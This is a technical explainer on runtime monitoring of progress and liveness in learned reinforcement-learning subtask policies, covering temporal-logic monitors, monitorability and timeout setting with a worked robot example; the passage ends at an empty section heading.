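# Runtime monitoring of progress and liveness in learned subtask policies

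## Why a lack of progress has no single moment of failure

Runtime monitoring means checking a system while it runs. A separate program, the monitor, reads the system's behaviour step by step and issues a verdict of satisfied, violated or inconclusive, or simply raises an alarm. Engineers use monitors when they cannot prove beforehand that a system will do what it should, and learned controllers are a common example. Reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial, error and reward, usually produces a neural network, and nobody can tell from the network's weights how it will behave in a place it has never encountered.

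A monitor can easily detect that a robot has hit a wall, because a sensor registers the impact immediately. It is harder to detect that a robot shuffling around in front of an open doorway is making no progress, because none of its movements is a mistake in itself, and each could belong to a run that ends well a minute later. The same is true of a language-model agent that keeps rerunning the same failing test. A person watching will eventually say that the robot or agent is stuck, but it is hard to explain what justifies that judgement, or why they made it then and not a minute earlier.

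### Subtasks and their contracts

The difficulty becomes pressing when many learned parts depend on one another. Long tasks are hard to learn in one piece, so researchers split them up and train a separate controller, called a subtask policy, for each part. *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) describes an algorithm called DIRL that converts a logical description of the task into a graph. Each vertex is a region that the system might be in, and each edge is the subtask of getting from one region to another while respecting certain limits on the way.

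DIRL's first example is a floor of nine connected rooms. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner and has to visit either the top-left or the bottom-right room, and then the top-right one, without touching an obstacle. The two routes have four edges in total. For an edge, DIRL trains a policy, estimates the probability P that the policy succeeds, and gives the edge a length of −log P. Adding these lengths along a path corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so the shortest path has the highest product of success probabilities, and Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm can look for it. DIRL trains a policy only when the search needs that edge's length. There is no direct way from the bottom-right room to the top-right one. The logical description doesn't include this fact, so the agent discovers it through that edge's poor success rate.

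DIRL measures a policy's success probability, whereas *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) sets a minimum that the policy must meet. Each subtask has a contract that specifies a set of entry states, a set of exit states, a time horizon T and a minimum probability p. A policy satisfies the contract if, from every entry state, it reaches an exit state within T steps with probability at least p. The paper's example is a labyrinth in which each room is a subtask. Some rooms contain lava, and touching it ends the run as a failure. The whole system must get from one corner to another with probability at least 0.95. A route through five rooms would meet that target if every room's policy succeeded with probability at least 0.99, since 0.99⁵ is about 0.951.

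The sum only works if each policy can start wherever the previous one may stop. Neary and colleagues prove that, under this condition, if every policy satisfies its contract, some composition of the policies meets the requirement on the whole task. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (2026) extends contracts to teams of agents, where one component can replace another that satisfies the same contract without rechecking the team's task.

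The composite system depends on each subtask policy reaching its goal. *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) presents the first version of the labyrinth framework, in which a policy that runs out of time fails its subtask and the whole composite run stops. Until then, the framework cannot tell a policy that is about to reach its goal from one that got stuck in its first minute. A policy's progress obligation is the part of its contract that requires it to reach its goal, and a progress monitor checks whether the policy is meeting that obligation.

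Because the contract requires success only with probability p, one stalled run does not refute it. If p is 0.95, a policy can fail in one run out of twenty and still satisfy the contract. A monitor that watches a single run can report trouble in that run, but checking whether the policy meets the required probability takes many runs.

### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists have had a precise account of the difference between the wall and the doorway since the 1980s. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, model a run as an infinite sequence of states. (Programs that end fit in too: their last state repeats for ever.) Such a sequence is a trace, and the finite part of it that an observer has seen so far is a prefix. A property is a set of traces, namely those that meet some requirement. Alpern and Schneider then pick out two kinds of property:

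- P is a safety property if every trace that violates P has a prefix after which nothing helps: whatever states follow that prefix, the result still violates P.
- P is a liveness property if no prefix is ever beyond help: for every finite sequence of states there is some continuation that makes the whole satisfy P.

To the second definition they attach a line of Cicero's, "While there's life there's hope."

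Temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences, has short names for three requirements. F p ("eventually p") is true of a trace if p holds in at least one state. G p ("always p") is true if p holds in every state. p U q ("p until q") is true if q holds in some state and p holds in every state before it. In DIRL's specification language, the first two are called "achieve" and "ensuring".

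A typical subtask contract, (no collision) U goal, combines reaching with avoiding. Alpern and Schneider use "until" as their example of a property that is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property, but is neither itself. The safety half of the contract forbids any collision before the goal, and the liveness half is F goal. They also prove that every property splits this way, so the progress obligation in any contract without a deadline can be studied separately.

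Suppose the robot hits the wall at step 412 before reaching the goal. No continuation of the run can remove the collision, so the violation is settled at that step. Lamport (2019) explains in *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness* that a trace that violates a safety property has a shortest violating prefix, and that the violation can be attributed to the last step of that prefix.

A robot that has hovered in front of a doorway for 412 steps, or 412 million, could still drive through it to the goal, and the whole run would then satisfy F goal. Every other prefix can also be extended to reach the goal, so there is no shortest violating prefix and no step at which the run fails. Lamport gives the example of a requirement that a variable x eventually equal 3, where only the entire infinite trace can show that it never does. Success does have a definite step, because F goal becomes true when the robot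 arrives and stays true. The reverse holds for "never collide", which is violated at the step of a collision but is not established as true at any step.

Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç illustrate the same asymmetry in *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* with a "ghost monitor", an imaginary device that tracks which final verdicts are still possible. One rule for a system that grants requests might be that no second request may arrive before the first is granted. The ghost monitor can rule out "satisfied" as soon as a second request arrives too early. If the rule is instead that every request must eventually be granted, the monitor can never rule out "satisfied", however long a request has been waiting. The ghost monitor has unlimited memory and computing power, so better programming of a real monitor cannot overcome this limit.

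Edsger Dijkstra, whose algorithm DIRL uses, argued more or less that one requirement of this kind, fairness, is empty. Fairness is roughly the demand that every process in a system eventually gets its turn. In *Another Position Paper on Fairness*, Schneider and Lamport (1988) replied that the same argument would make termination meaningless too, because nobody can refute "this program will finish" by watching the program for a finite time. They later added that the real case for fairness is its usefulness in reasoning about concurrent systems. That is a good defence of liveness as a tool for proofs, but it is less help to an operator who has a robot in front of a door and must decide whether to send someone.

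The argument so far has a gap, because the definition of liveness allows any continuation, including ones the system could never produce. Under this definition, a robot with a dead battery still has a continuation in which it drives to the goal. *Fairness and Hyperfairness* (Lamport, 2000) uses a stricter notion, machine closure. A description of what a system can do and a requirement on it are machine closed if the system can extend every finite run it can produce into one that meets the requirement, so it never reaches a point where the requirement is impossible to meet.

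A lack of progress can have a single moment of failure when machine closure fails. In an example from Lamport's later note, a number starts at 1, every step that changes it multiplies it by a whole number from 2 to 7, and the requirement is that the number be odd infinitely often. The first multiplication by an even number makes the requirement impossible to meet, because the number stays even from then on. Similarly, a robot can no longer reach its goal once it pulls a self-locking door shut behind it with the goal on the other side. A monitor could catch such failures as they happen if it had a correct model of what the system can still do. Stalls are harder to detect when success remains possible at every step but never happens.

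### Ways of not arriving

A run has stalled when it has stopped getting closer to its goal. Stalled runs can look very different from one another, and they can look like runs that are slow or taking a sensible detour.

A robot standing still is the easiest stall to see, but logically it is not a failure as long as it might end. Adding or deleting repetitions of a state does not change whether a trace satisfies a property written in TLA+, Lamport's specification language. A trace with an hour-long pause therefore satisfies the same properties as one with a one-second pause, if the robot moves on afterwards. Many policies that work correctly pause to wait for a person to pass or for a gripper to close.

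Oscillation is harder to notice than a complete stop. A robot that moves left, right, and left again changes position at every step, so a detector that only checks for motion does not flag it. The discrete equivalent is an agent that cycles through the same three actions.

A run that progresses slowly is not strictly stalled, because it still gets closer to the goal and will satisfy F goal, only later than planned. Slow progress can violate the contract only if the contract mentions time or speed.

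Regress, or movement away from the goal, often happens when nothing is wrong, though it looks like the clearest sign of trouble. For example, a robot backing out of a dead end is doing the right thing, even though its straight-line distance to the goal is increasing. To tell a detour from a real setback, a monitor needs a better progress measure than straight-line distance, where a progress measure is a number computed from the state that should fall as the goal comes nearer. Even a good measure will sometimes rise by chance in a healthy run.

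### A robot on a slope

A small numerical example brings these difficulties together, and it will return in later sections. It comes from Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*. A robot starts at distance 10 from its target and stops once its distance is 1 or less. Each step either carries it 0.01 forwards or makes it slip 0.01 backwards. On flat ground it slips with probability 1/4, so on average a step gains

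0.75 × 0.01 − 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.005,

and the 9 units to the goal take about 1,800 steps.

A slope lies between distances 7 and 3 and is steepest at 5. On it, the slip probability at distance x rises to 1/4 + a·(1 − |x − 5|/2), where a sets the slope's severity. The average change in distance per step becomes −0.005 + 0.02·a·(1 − |x − 5|/2), and a negative value means progress. Giacobbe and colleagues ran the robot with a at 1/16, 1/8 and 1/4, which removes a quarter, half and all of the average progress at the steepest point, respectively. This is slow progress in the sense above, because the average movement is not backwards at any distance.

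With a = 1/2, a value their formula allows but their experiments did not include, the robot gets stuck:

| Distance from target | Slip probability | Average change in distance per step |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (slope begins) | 0.25 | −0.005 |
| 6.5 | 0.375 | −0.0025 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5.5 | 0.625 | +0.0025 |
| 5 (steepest) | 0.75 | +0.005 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 (slope ends) | 0.25 | −0.005 |

The robot tends to stay near distance 6. At 6.5 it still advances on average, at 5.5 it moves back on average, and at 6 each step is equally likely to go either way. The backward drift ends at distance 4, and a robot that got past that point would, on average, carry on to the goal.

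The robot reaches the slope near step 600. From there, its average gap to distance 6 halves about every 140 steps, so its average distance is near 6.5 at step 740 and near 6.13 at step 1,000. After that it wanders around 6, mostly within 0.2. Every step still moves it by 0.01, and it takes the same two kinds of step as on flat ground, only in different proportions. The run changes from healthy to stalled over those few hundred steps, and no single step in the record marks the change.

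A progress monitor can therefore make two kinds of error. A false alarm is an alarm raised while the policy is keeping its contract. A monitor that sounded at the first backward step would raise one on a healthy robot after four steps on average. The detection delay is the time between the start of a stall and the alarm. A monitor that waited until step 100,000 would almost never raise a false alarm, since a healthy robot finishes near step 1,800, but it would leave the stuck robot on the slope for more than 99,000 steps. Because the stall has no sharp beginning, measuring the delay requires a convention for when the stall starts. Giacobbe and colleagues count from the first entry into the region where the promised progress fails, which for this robot is the edge of the slope, near step 600.

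The stuck robot satisfies F goal with probability one. Its slip probability never exceeds 3/4, so every step goes forwards with probability at least 1/4. From distance 7 or nearer, 600 forward steps in a row are enough to reach the goal, and the chance of such a streak is at least (1/4)^600, roughly 10^−361. This bound is tiny, but it is above zero and does not shrink from one attempt to the next. The robot never runs out of attempts, because beyond distance 7 the ground is flat and the average movement brings it back to the slope. If every attempt succeeds with probability at least ε, the chance that k attempts all fail is at most (1 − ε)^k, which goes to zero as k grows.

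The robot does not need a perfect streak, so the true waiting time is much shorter than 10^361 steps. To escape, it has to move from 6 to 4, a distance of two hundred steps over which a slip is at least as likely as an advance. The odds against it multiply over that distance to about 10^45, and the time it spends near 6 and near 4 contributes roughly another factor of a thousand. The mean time to the goal is therefore on the order of 10^48 steps. At a million steps a second, that is 10^42 seconds, while the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old.

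If the contract contains only F goal, the robot on the slope is not violating it, and any alarm would be false. But an operator wants the robot to arrive in time to be useful, and "eventually" is too weak to express this. The contract also needs a deadline, which makes progress checkable at a definite step, or a rate of approach, such as the 0.005 per step that the robot achieved on flat ground but no longer achieves at distance 6.

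## Temporal-logic monitors with three or four verdicts

Before an engineer adds a deadline or a rate to a contract, it helps to know how much a monitor can do without either. The usual notation for contracts is linear temporal logic (LTL), which has the operators F, G and U, a further operator X ("at the next step"), and the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if ... then". An LTL formula is true or false of an infinite trace, but a monitor only ever has a prefix. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, deal with this mismatch by giving formulas a second meaning, LTL3, which assigns one of three values to a formula and a prefix:

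- true, if every infinite continuation of the prefix satisfies the formula;
- false, if every infinite continuation violates it;
- inconclusive, if some continuations satisfy it and others violate it.

The three verdicts are "satisfied", "violated" and "inconclusive". A prefix with the verdict "satisfied" is a good prefix, and one with the verdict "violated" is a bad prefix.

Earlier versions of LTL for finite sequences had only two truth values. Bauer and colleagues argue that this is misleading for monitoring, because a run in which nothing decisive has happened yet must count as a success or a failure. With three values, a conclusive verdict never changes as the run continues. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, proves this by observing that every run that extends a longer prefix also extends the shorter one, so a verdict shared by all extensions of the shorter prefix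 still holds for the longer one. A monitor that implements the three-valued definition reports a violation at the first step after which no continuation can satisfy the property.

### From a formula to a monitor

A program cannot apply the definition directly, since there are infinitely many continuations and each is infinitely long. Bauer and colleagues compile the formula into a finite-state machine instead. The machine changes state with every observation, and each state has a fixed verdict. The construction has six steps:

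1. Write down the formula φ and its negation ¬φ.
2. Translate each into a Büchi automaton. This is a graph with observations on its edges and some of its states marked as accepting. It accepts an infinite trace if some path that matches the trace passes through accepting states infinitely often.
3. For each state of each automaton, test whether the automaton accepts any infinite trace at all from there. This means looking for a loop that contains an accepting state and that a path from the tested state can reach.
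4. Mark the states that pass the test, and from now on use the automata on finite prefixes. The automaton for φ accepts a prefix if it can end in a marked state, which happens exactly when some continuation satisfies φ. The automaton for ¬φ accepts a prefix exactly when some continuation violates φ.
5. Make both automata deterministic. An automaton may offer several moves for one observation, so replace it with a machine that keeps track of the whole set of states the automaton could be in.
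6. Run the two machines side by side as a single machine, and merge any states that lead to the same verdicts whatever comes next.

The verdict depends on which of the two machines still accepts the prefix. If the machine for φ rejects it, no continuation of the run can satisfy φ, and the verdict is "violated". If the machine for ¬φ rejects it, every continuation satisfies φ, and the verdict is "satisfied". If both accept it, the verdict is "inconclusive".

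Steps 2 and 5 can each make the automata exponentially larger, so in the worst case the monitor's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. For some formulas, no smaller deterministic monitor exists. This matters little in practice. In *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring*, Mascle, Neider and colleagues ran the construction on 97 formulas from real specifications, and no monitor had more than six states. For harder formulas, the sets of step 5 can be computed during the run instead of building the full monitor. Bauer's free program *LTL3 Tools* (2008–2018) takes a formula and draws the monitor, with good states in green, bad ones in red and inconclusive ones in yellow.

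### A monitor built by hand

The contract "avoid the hazard until reaching the goal", or (¬hazard) U goal, is small enough to compile by hand. Bauer and colleagues work through a formula of the same shape, which forbids a program to start new threads until it has finished initialising. Only three kinds of observation matter here: neither event, the goal, or the hazard without the goal. A hazard at the same step as the goal counts as the goal, because "until" restricts only the steps before it. An engineer can forbid this too by writing (¬hazard) U (goal and ¬hazard).

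The automaton for the contract has two states, "pending" and "arrived". It stays in "pending" while neither the goal nor a hazard occurs. When the goal occurs, it moves to "arrived" and remains there whatever happens later. The "pending" state has no edge for a hazard, so the path ends if one occurs there. Only "arrived" is accepting, because a trace that stays pending forever breaks the contract.

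The automaton for the negation has two states, "pending" and "broken". It too stays in "pending" while neither event occurs. A hazard moves it permanently to "broken", and "pending" has no edge for the goal. Both states are accepting because a run can break the contract either by meeting the hazard first or by never reaching the goal.

All four states pass the test in step 3. From "pending" in the first automaton, the goal could come at the next step. From "pending" in the second, a trace in which nothing ever happens is one that the automaton accepts. Neither automaton offers a choice of moves, so step 5 changes nothing, and running them side by side gives three combinations:

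| What has happened so far | Automaton for the contract | Automaton for its negation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither event | pending | pending | inconclusive |
| Goal came first | arrived | no path left | satisfied |
| Hazard came first | no path left | broken | violated |

The finished monitor detects every violation of the contract's safety half at the step where the hazard occurs, but no violations of the liveness half. When a run stalls, both automata stay in "pending" no matter how many more steps pass.

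If the hazard for the robot on the slope is a collision that never happens, the monitor on flat ground reports "inconclusive" for about 1,800 steps and then "satisfied". With a = 1/2, the robot gets stuck, and the monitor still reports "inconclusive" at step 100,000 and continues to do so for about 10^48 steps on average. No rule that uses only the verdicts can tell the two robots apart during roughly the first 1,800 steps, because the outputs are identical.

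In model checking, a program explores a complete description of a system before it runs, and a finite system that can return to an earlier state can repeat the loop for ever. Bauer and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot detect loops this way, because it usually observes only a few variables, and two moments with the same observed values may be different states of the robot. The robot on the slope also revisits the same distances hundreds of times without ever losing the ability to move on.

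### What "monitorable" promises

Without the hazard, the contract is just F goal, and its monitor has two states, pending and arrived. Since F goal is a liveness property, the monitor can confirm arrival but never rule it out.

For other progress requirements, the monitor can never give a positive verdict either. An example is "every request is eventually granted", written G(request → F grant), where the arrow means "if ... then". Every prefix can be continued into a run that satisfies this requirement, as the ghost monitor illustrated, and into one that violates it, because a request could follow with no further grants. Both automata therefore accept every prefix, and step 6 merges all states into one with the verdict "inconclusive". A monitor for a delivery robot that must eventually carry out every order will always give this verdict, however well or badly the robot works.

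Bauer and colleagues call a prefix ugly if no finite extension of it is good or bad, so that further monitoring is pointless. An inconclusive prefix need not be ugly. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) illustrates this with a pending "until", which one more observation can turn either way. Two notions of monitorability build on the idea of an ugly prefix:

- A formula is strongly monitorable if it has no ugly prefix, so that a conclusive verdict always remains possible.
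- A formula is weakly monitorable if at least one prefix is not ugly, so that a conclusive verdict is possible in some runs.

*A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) uses p ∧ GFp ("p holds now, and p holds infinitely often") as its example of a formula that is only weakly monitorable. If p stands for "the battery is full", a robot that starts with a half-empty battery violates the formula at once. If it starts with a full battery, no later observation can show whether the formula holds. "The robot slips only finitely often" is not even weakly monitorable, because any finite record is consistent with both finitely many and infinitely many slips.

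The two notions come from a single definition by Pnueli and Zaks, which Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues found could be read in two ways in *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019). They prefer to describe monitors by what they guarantee, which is more useful for progress. F goal is strongly monitorable only because the robot might still reach the goal after any prefix, but the operator wants to know when it won't. The monitor for F goal is satisfaction-complete, meaning that it accepts every trace that satisfies the formula. A monitor for "never collide" is violation-complete, meaning that it rejects every trace that violates the formula. A stall detector would have to be violation-complete for F goal, and no such monitor exists.

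A small change in wording can make even a contract's positive verdict unreachable. Aceto and colleagues discuss the requirement "failure never occurs and eventually success is reached", (G ¬failure) ∧ (F success), which resembles the hazard contract but also forbids failures after the goal. The monitor cannot report "satisfied" when the robot succeeds, because a failure may still follow, or "violated" while the robot stalls, because success may still follow. The requirement is still strongly monitorable, because a failure at any time would violate it. For a subtask policy that hands over to another policy at its goal, "until" is the better choice, because its verdict "satisfied" can trigger the handover.

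Requirements that never get a verdict are common. Bauer and colleagues took their test formulas from a catalogue of specification patterns by Dwyer and colleagues, which covers requirements such as "an event P must always be followed by an event Q". Of its 447 entries, 108 were labelled LTL, and 97 of those were correct LTL formulas. For 43 of the 97, or 44 per cent, the monitor consisted of a single inconclusive state. (Bauer and colleagues later give the number as 44, but Mascle and colleagues repeated the experiment and counted 43.) The other 54 formulas were strongly monitorable. This tally understates the problem for progress, because it would count F goal as a success.

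### Presumably true and presumably false

In *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart propose RV-LTL, a four-valued logic that divides LTL3's many inconclusive verdicts into two kinds. It keeps LTL3's conclusive verdicts. Where LTL3 is inconclusive, RV-LTL evaluates the formula as though the run had ended at the current step. The verdict is "presumably true" if the shortened run satisfies the formula and "presumably false" otherwise. The monitor again runs two machines side by side, one for LTL3 and one for finite runs.

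A finite run has no step after its last, so Bauer and colleagues split the operator X ("next") into two versions. The strong version requires that there is a next step and that the formula holds there. The weak version requires the formula to hold at the next step only if there is one. "Eventually φ" uses the strong version, so it is true if φ holds now or if there is a next step at which "eventually φ" holds. "Always φ" uses the weak version, so it is true if φ holds now and "always φ" holds at the next step, if there is one. When the run ends, "eventually φ" is therefore false if φ never held, and "always φ" is true if φ held at every step.

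This is why "presumably false" is not evidence of a stall. For F goal, the verdict is "presumably false" at every step until the robot arrives. A healthy robot on flat ground gets about 1,800 of these verdicts before it gets "satisfied", and the robot on the slope gets the same ones. Treating "presumably false" as an alarm would cause a false alarm on every run, starting at step 1. The verdict means only that the robot hasn't arrived yet, and "presumably" doesn't indicate how likely it is to arrive. The same is true of the hazard contract while neither event has occurred.

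The opposite error is also possible. Morgenstern, Gesell and Schneider object that RV-LTL can return "presumably true" for every prefix of a run that violates the property. One kind of formula they consider is FG p₁ ∨ FG p₂, which could mean "the robot eventually settles in the left room, or eventually settles in the right room". If the robot shuttles between the two rooms for ever, the full trace violates this formula. But every prefix ends with the robot in one of the rooms, which counts as settling there even if only for that step, so the monitor always reports "presumably true".

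### Degrees of violation

Mascle and colleagues make verdicts more informative in another way, with a robust version of LTL. Their monitor outputs four values, each of which is 1, 0 or still open. For "always p", the values show, in decreasing order of strictness, whether p holds at every step, at every step from some point on, infinitely often, or at least once. Their example is a drone that should fly stably for its whole mission. After a shaky take-off, an ordinary monitor reports a violation and gives no further information. The robust monitor reports that the strictest condition is violated but leaves the other three open. When the drone steadies itself, the weakest condition becomes true.

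Under this logic, all 97 formulas from the catalogue are monitorable, including the 43 problematic ones. Among the formulas that both methods can handle, the monitors are about 1.5 times as large on average. The extra detail is worth having for requirements of the form "always p", but it does very little for progress, as the definitions show.

This logic has no weaker degrees of "eventually." All four values of F goal depend on whether the robot reaches the goal at least once, so they stay open until it arrives and then all become 1. Until then, a stalled robot produces the same four open values as one that is making progress.

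For GF dock, "the robot returns to its dock infinitely often", the first three values are all equivalent to the original requirement and stay open forever. The fourth is for the weaker requirement that the robot visits the dock at least once, and it becomes 1 on the first visit. For G(request → F grant), the fourth value becomes 1 even more easily, at the first step without a request, because "if there is a request, a grant follows" is trivially true there. An unanswered request never turns any of the values to 0. Both formulas still count as monitorable because a prefix is ugly in this logic only if all four values stay open whatever follows, so one settled value is enough.

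RV-LTL and the approach of Mascle and colleagues refine the verdict without using any further information about the run. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) uses more information about the run and attaches a confidence level to a true-or-false prediction.

### Keeping track of open obligations

These monitors cannot detect a stall, but they can establish when a stall would matter. A progress obligation is open from the moment the policy is required to do something until it does it. For "every request is eventually granted", the RV-LTL monitor needs only two states. It reports "presumably true" while no request is waiting and "presumably false" while one is. If requests arrive at steps 40 and 130 and a grant at step 95, the verdict becomes "presumably false" at 40, "presumably true" at 95 and "presumably false" again at 130. By step 200, the second obligation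 has been open for 70 steps.

The LTL3 monitor for the same formula does not track whether a request is waiting. It merges states that lead to the same future verdicts, and since its verdict is always "inconclusive", it merges "a request is waiting" with "no request is waiting". RV-LTL is better for tracking waiting requests, even though its verdicts don't predict the outcome.

Sometimes the monitor's state is more informative than any verdict. The nine-room task of Jothimurugan and colleagues requires the agent to make two stops in order. Leaving the obstacles aside, the formula is F(first stop ∧ F last stop), and its LTL3 monitor has three states: no stop made, first stop made, and finished. The LTL3 verdict is "inconclusive" in the first two states, and RV-LTL would give "presumably false" in both. But the monitor moves from the first state to the second when one subtask policy has done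 its part and the next becomes responsible for the remaining stop. An engineer who wants to know which policy to watch should therefore log the state as well as the verdict.

The formula also determines when a request counts as granted, sometimes in a way its writer did not intend. If requests arrive at steps 130 and 150 and one grant follows at step 160, both count as granted under G(request → F grant). If each request needs its own grant, the requests must carry labels, and the engineer has to run a separate copy of the monitor for each request.

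Once the obligation's opening time is recorded, other monitors can do what temporal logic cannot. A timeout compares the obligation's age with a limit. A distance monitor can record how far the robot is from the goal at the opening, 10 in the slope example, and check whether that distance falls. Both monitors can stop when the obligation closes, and if it closes with a conclusive verdict, they never need to resume for that subtask.

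Starting and stopping the monitors at the right time prevents false alarms. A detector that looked only at movement would flag a robot that has arrived and parked, one that is waiting for its next order, and one that is stuck, even though only the stuck robot has an open obligation.

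## Timeouts and how to set them

The simplest way to act on an open obligation is to limit its age. Suppose a contract requires the robot to reach the goal within T steps, written F≤T goal, instead of eventually. If the robot has not reached the goal by step T, the contract is violated at that step, and nothing later can change that. The first T steps are then a bad prefix, so F≤T goal is a safety property. If the robot reaches the goal in time, the monitor reports "satisfied" on arrival. Either way, the monitor reaches a conclusive verdict by step T.

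Engineers call such requirements bounded liveness. *Assurance of Distributed Algorithms and Systems* (Liu and Stoller, 2020) presents a framework for checking programs that run on several computers and cooperate by sending messages. The liveness properties it checks are all bounded, because every run of a practical system is finite.

The deadline makes the contract stricter. A robot that arrives one step late satisfies F goal but violates F≤T goal, and no choice of T makes the two equivalent. Without a deadline, a monitor for "every request is eventually granted" can only report "inconclusive". Adding one lets the monitor report "violated" as soon as a request has waited longer than T, but it still can't report "satisfied", because a later request may not be granted in time.

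### Monitors that read a clock

Ordinary LTL can express a deadline only by counting steps with a chain of "next" operators, so a deadline of 1,920 steps needs a monitor with about that many states. Timed logics use clocks instead. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart extend the three verdicts to timed LTL, in which every event has a timestamp, in *Monitoring of real-time properties*. Each kind of event has two clocks, one for the time since it last happened and one for the time until it next happens. A deadline is a condition on the second clock. For example, when a request arrives, the time until the next grant must be at most T. That time is not yet known when the request arrives, so the monitor stores the condition and checks it against later events.

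In this definition, the verdict depends only on the events so far and their times. If a robot sends no more events, the verdict stays the same, even after the deadline. In *Time for Timed Monitorability*, Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues (2025) also give the monitor the current time, so the verdict can become final without a new event. They write requirements in Metric Interval Temporal Logic (MITL), which attaches a time interval to each operator. Applied to a robot, one of their examples requires it to reach the goal within the first 10 time units and to have no collision during the first 20. If the robot reaches the goal at time 3 and a harmless event follows at time 7, the verdict is still inconclusive, because a collision could come at time 15. If nothing else happens, the verdict at time 22 is "satisfied".

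Grosen and colleagues also replace the bare verdict "inconclusive" with a time-horizon verdict, which gives the minimum time before the monitor could report "satisfied" and the minimum time before it could report "violated". Their example requires an event b between times 20 and 40. At time 5.1, with no b so far, at least 14.9 time units must pass before the monitor can report "satisfied" and at least 34.9 before it can report "violated". For "eventually a" without a deadline, the first number is 0, because a could happen immediately, and the second is infinite. An operator can see from the infinite value that this monitor will never detect a stall.

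The horizons also save computation, since there is no need to query the monitor before the earlier horizon, when it cannot give a conclusive verdict. Grosen and colleagues prove that a program can always compute the horizons if the requirement is written as a deterministic timed automaton, a state machine with clocks that never has a choice of moves. A simple deadline can be written this way with only one clock.

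The horizons depend on the formula and the clock but not on the robot's speed. With a deadline at step 1,920, the horizon for "violated" at step 600 is 1,320 steps. But the slope robot moves at most 0.01 per step, so from distance 6 it needs at least 500 steps to reach the goal at distance 1. If it is still at distance 6 after step 1,420, it can no longer meet the deadline, and a monitor that accounted for its maximum speed could raise the alarm 500 steps early.

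### Deadlines and inactivity timers

A deadline for the whole subtask starts when the obligation opens and runs until the policy arrives or the time is up. An inactivity timer has a shorter limit and restarts whenever the policy reaches a milestone, such as a new room or a closed gripper. It can detect a stall long before the whole subtask is overdue. (For language-model agents, the usual whole-task deadline is a limit on the number of turns.)

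The choice of milestone matters. In ordinary software, many inactivity timers wait for heartbeats, short messages that a process sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. Lou, Huang and Smith (2019) distinguish such crash detectors, which observe a process from outside, from watchdogs, which run within the program and check whether it is working properly. A heartbeat would be useless for the robot on the slope, because the robot is working properly and takes every step when it should. A timer that restarts at every movement would fail for the same reason.

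Distance is a better milestone. Suppose the timer restarts each time the robot comes a whole unit closer than it has ever been. On flat ground a unit takes 200 steps on average, with a standard deviation of about 24. With a limit of 270 steps per unit, about 5 per cent of healthy runs trigger a false alarm somewhere on the nine-unit journey. With a = 1/2, where the robot gets stuck, it enters the slope at distance 7 near step 600 and drifts more and more slowly towards 6. In about 99 runs out of 100 it does not reach 6 within 270 steps, and the alarm comes near step 870.

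The words "than it has ever been" are essential because the stuck robot eventually reaches distance 6 and then crosses it repeatedly. If every crossing restarted the timer, the robot could wander there forever without triggering an alarm. Counting each milestone only once prevents this and limits the whole run to nine times 270 steps, or 2,430.

Many subtasks have no such milestones. A policy searching for an object in a cluttered room may make no measurable progress for minutes and then succeed within seconds. A deadline for the whole subtask can still be set, since it requires only a clock and a way to recognise the goal.

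### Taking T from the contract or from past runs

If the contract includes a time horizon, as in the labyrinth framework of Neary and colleagues, the engineer can use it as T. An alarm at T then reports a fact, namely that this run missed its deadline. It does not show that the policy has broken its contract, which allows some runs to fail. (Splitting a deadline for the whole task among its subtasks is a separate problem.)

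Contract deadlines are often generous. If the slope robot's contract allowed 10,000 steps, a monitor using that limit would leave a stuck robot on the slope for more than 9,000 steps. An engineer who has recorded successful runs can choose a tighter limit, such as the time within which 95 per cent of them finished.

On flat ground, an engineer can calculate the slope robot's timeout without any recordings. The mean arrival time is 1,800 steps, so only the spread is missing. The robot has to make 900 more forward steps than backward ones. Counted in such steps, it advances by 0.5 per step on average, with a variance of 0.75, so its arrival time has

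variance = 900 × 0.75 / 0.5³ = 5,400,

and hence a standard deviation of about 73 steps. The arrival times follow a roughly normal distribution, for which 5 per cent of values lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. The 5 per cent timeout is therefore 1,800 + 1.645 × 73, or about step 1,920.

The stuck robot will almost certainly trigger the deadline alarm, but only about 1,320 steps after it enters the slope near step 600. The inactivity timer detects the problem in 270 steps, with about the same rate of false alarms. The deadline is slower because it must allow for the whole journey, including the 1,200 steps that a healthy robot would still need from the edge of the slope.

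The distribution of arrival times is unknown for most learned policies, but conformal prediction, a method for turning past data into error guarantees, can set the timeout T without it. Given the times of n successful runs, setting T to the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest time, where the brackets mean rounding up, limits the probability of a false alarm to α. With 99 runs and α = 5 per cent, T is the 95th smallest time.

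If a new successful run and the 99 old ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order of their 100 times is equally likely, the new time is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It exceeds the 95th smallest of the old times only if it takes one of the last five places, which has a probability of 5/100. Ties can only make a false alarm less likely. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution, so it also holds for skewed and heavy-tailed times.

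For α = 5 per cent, the rule requires at least 19 runs, and with exactly 19 the timeout is the duration of the slowest run. With 18, the timeout would have to be the 19th smallest of 18 times, which does not exist, so no finite timeout has the guarantee.

The 5 per cent false-alarm rate is also an average over all the sets of 99 runs that the engineer might have recorded. A particular set may contain unusually many fast runs, which makes the timeout too short. For continuous times, the true false-alarm rate of a timeout set from 99 runs is between about 2 and 9 per cent in nine cases out of ten. With 999 runs, it is rarely more than about 1.5 percentage points away from 5 per cent.

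### Timeouts for restarting

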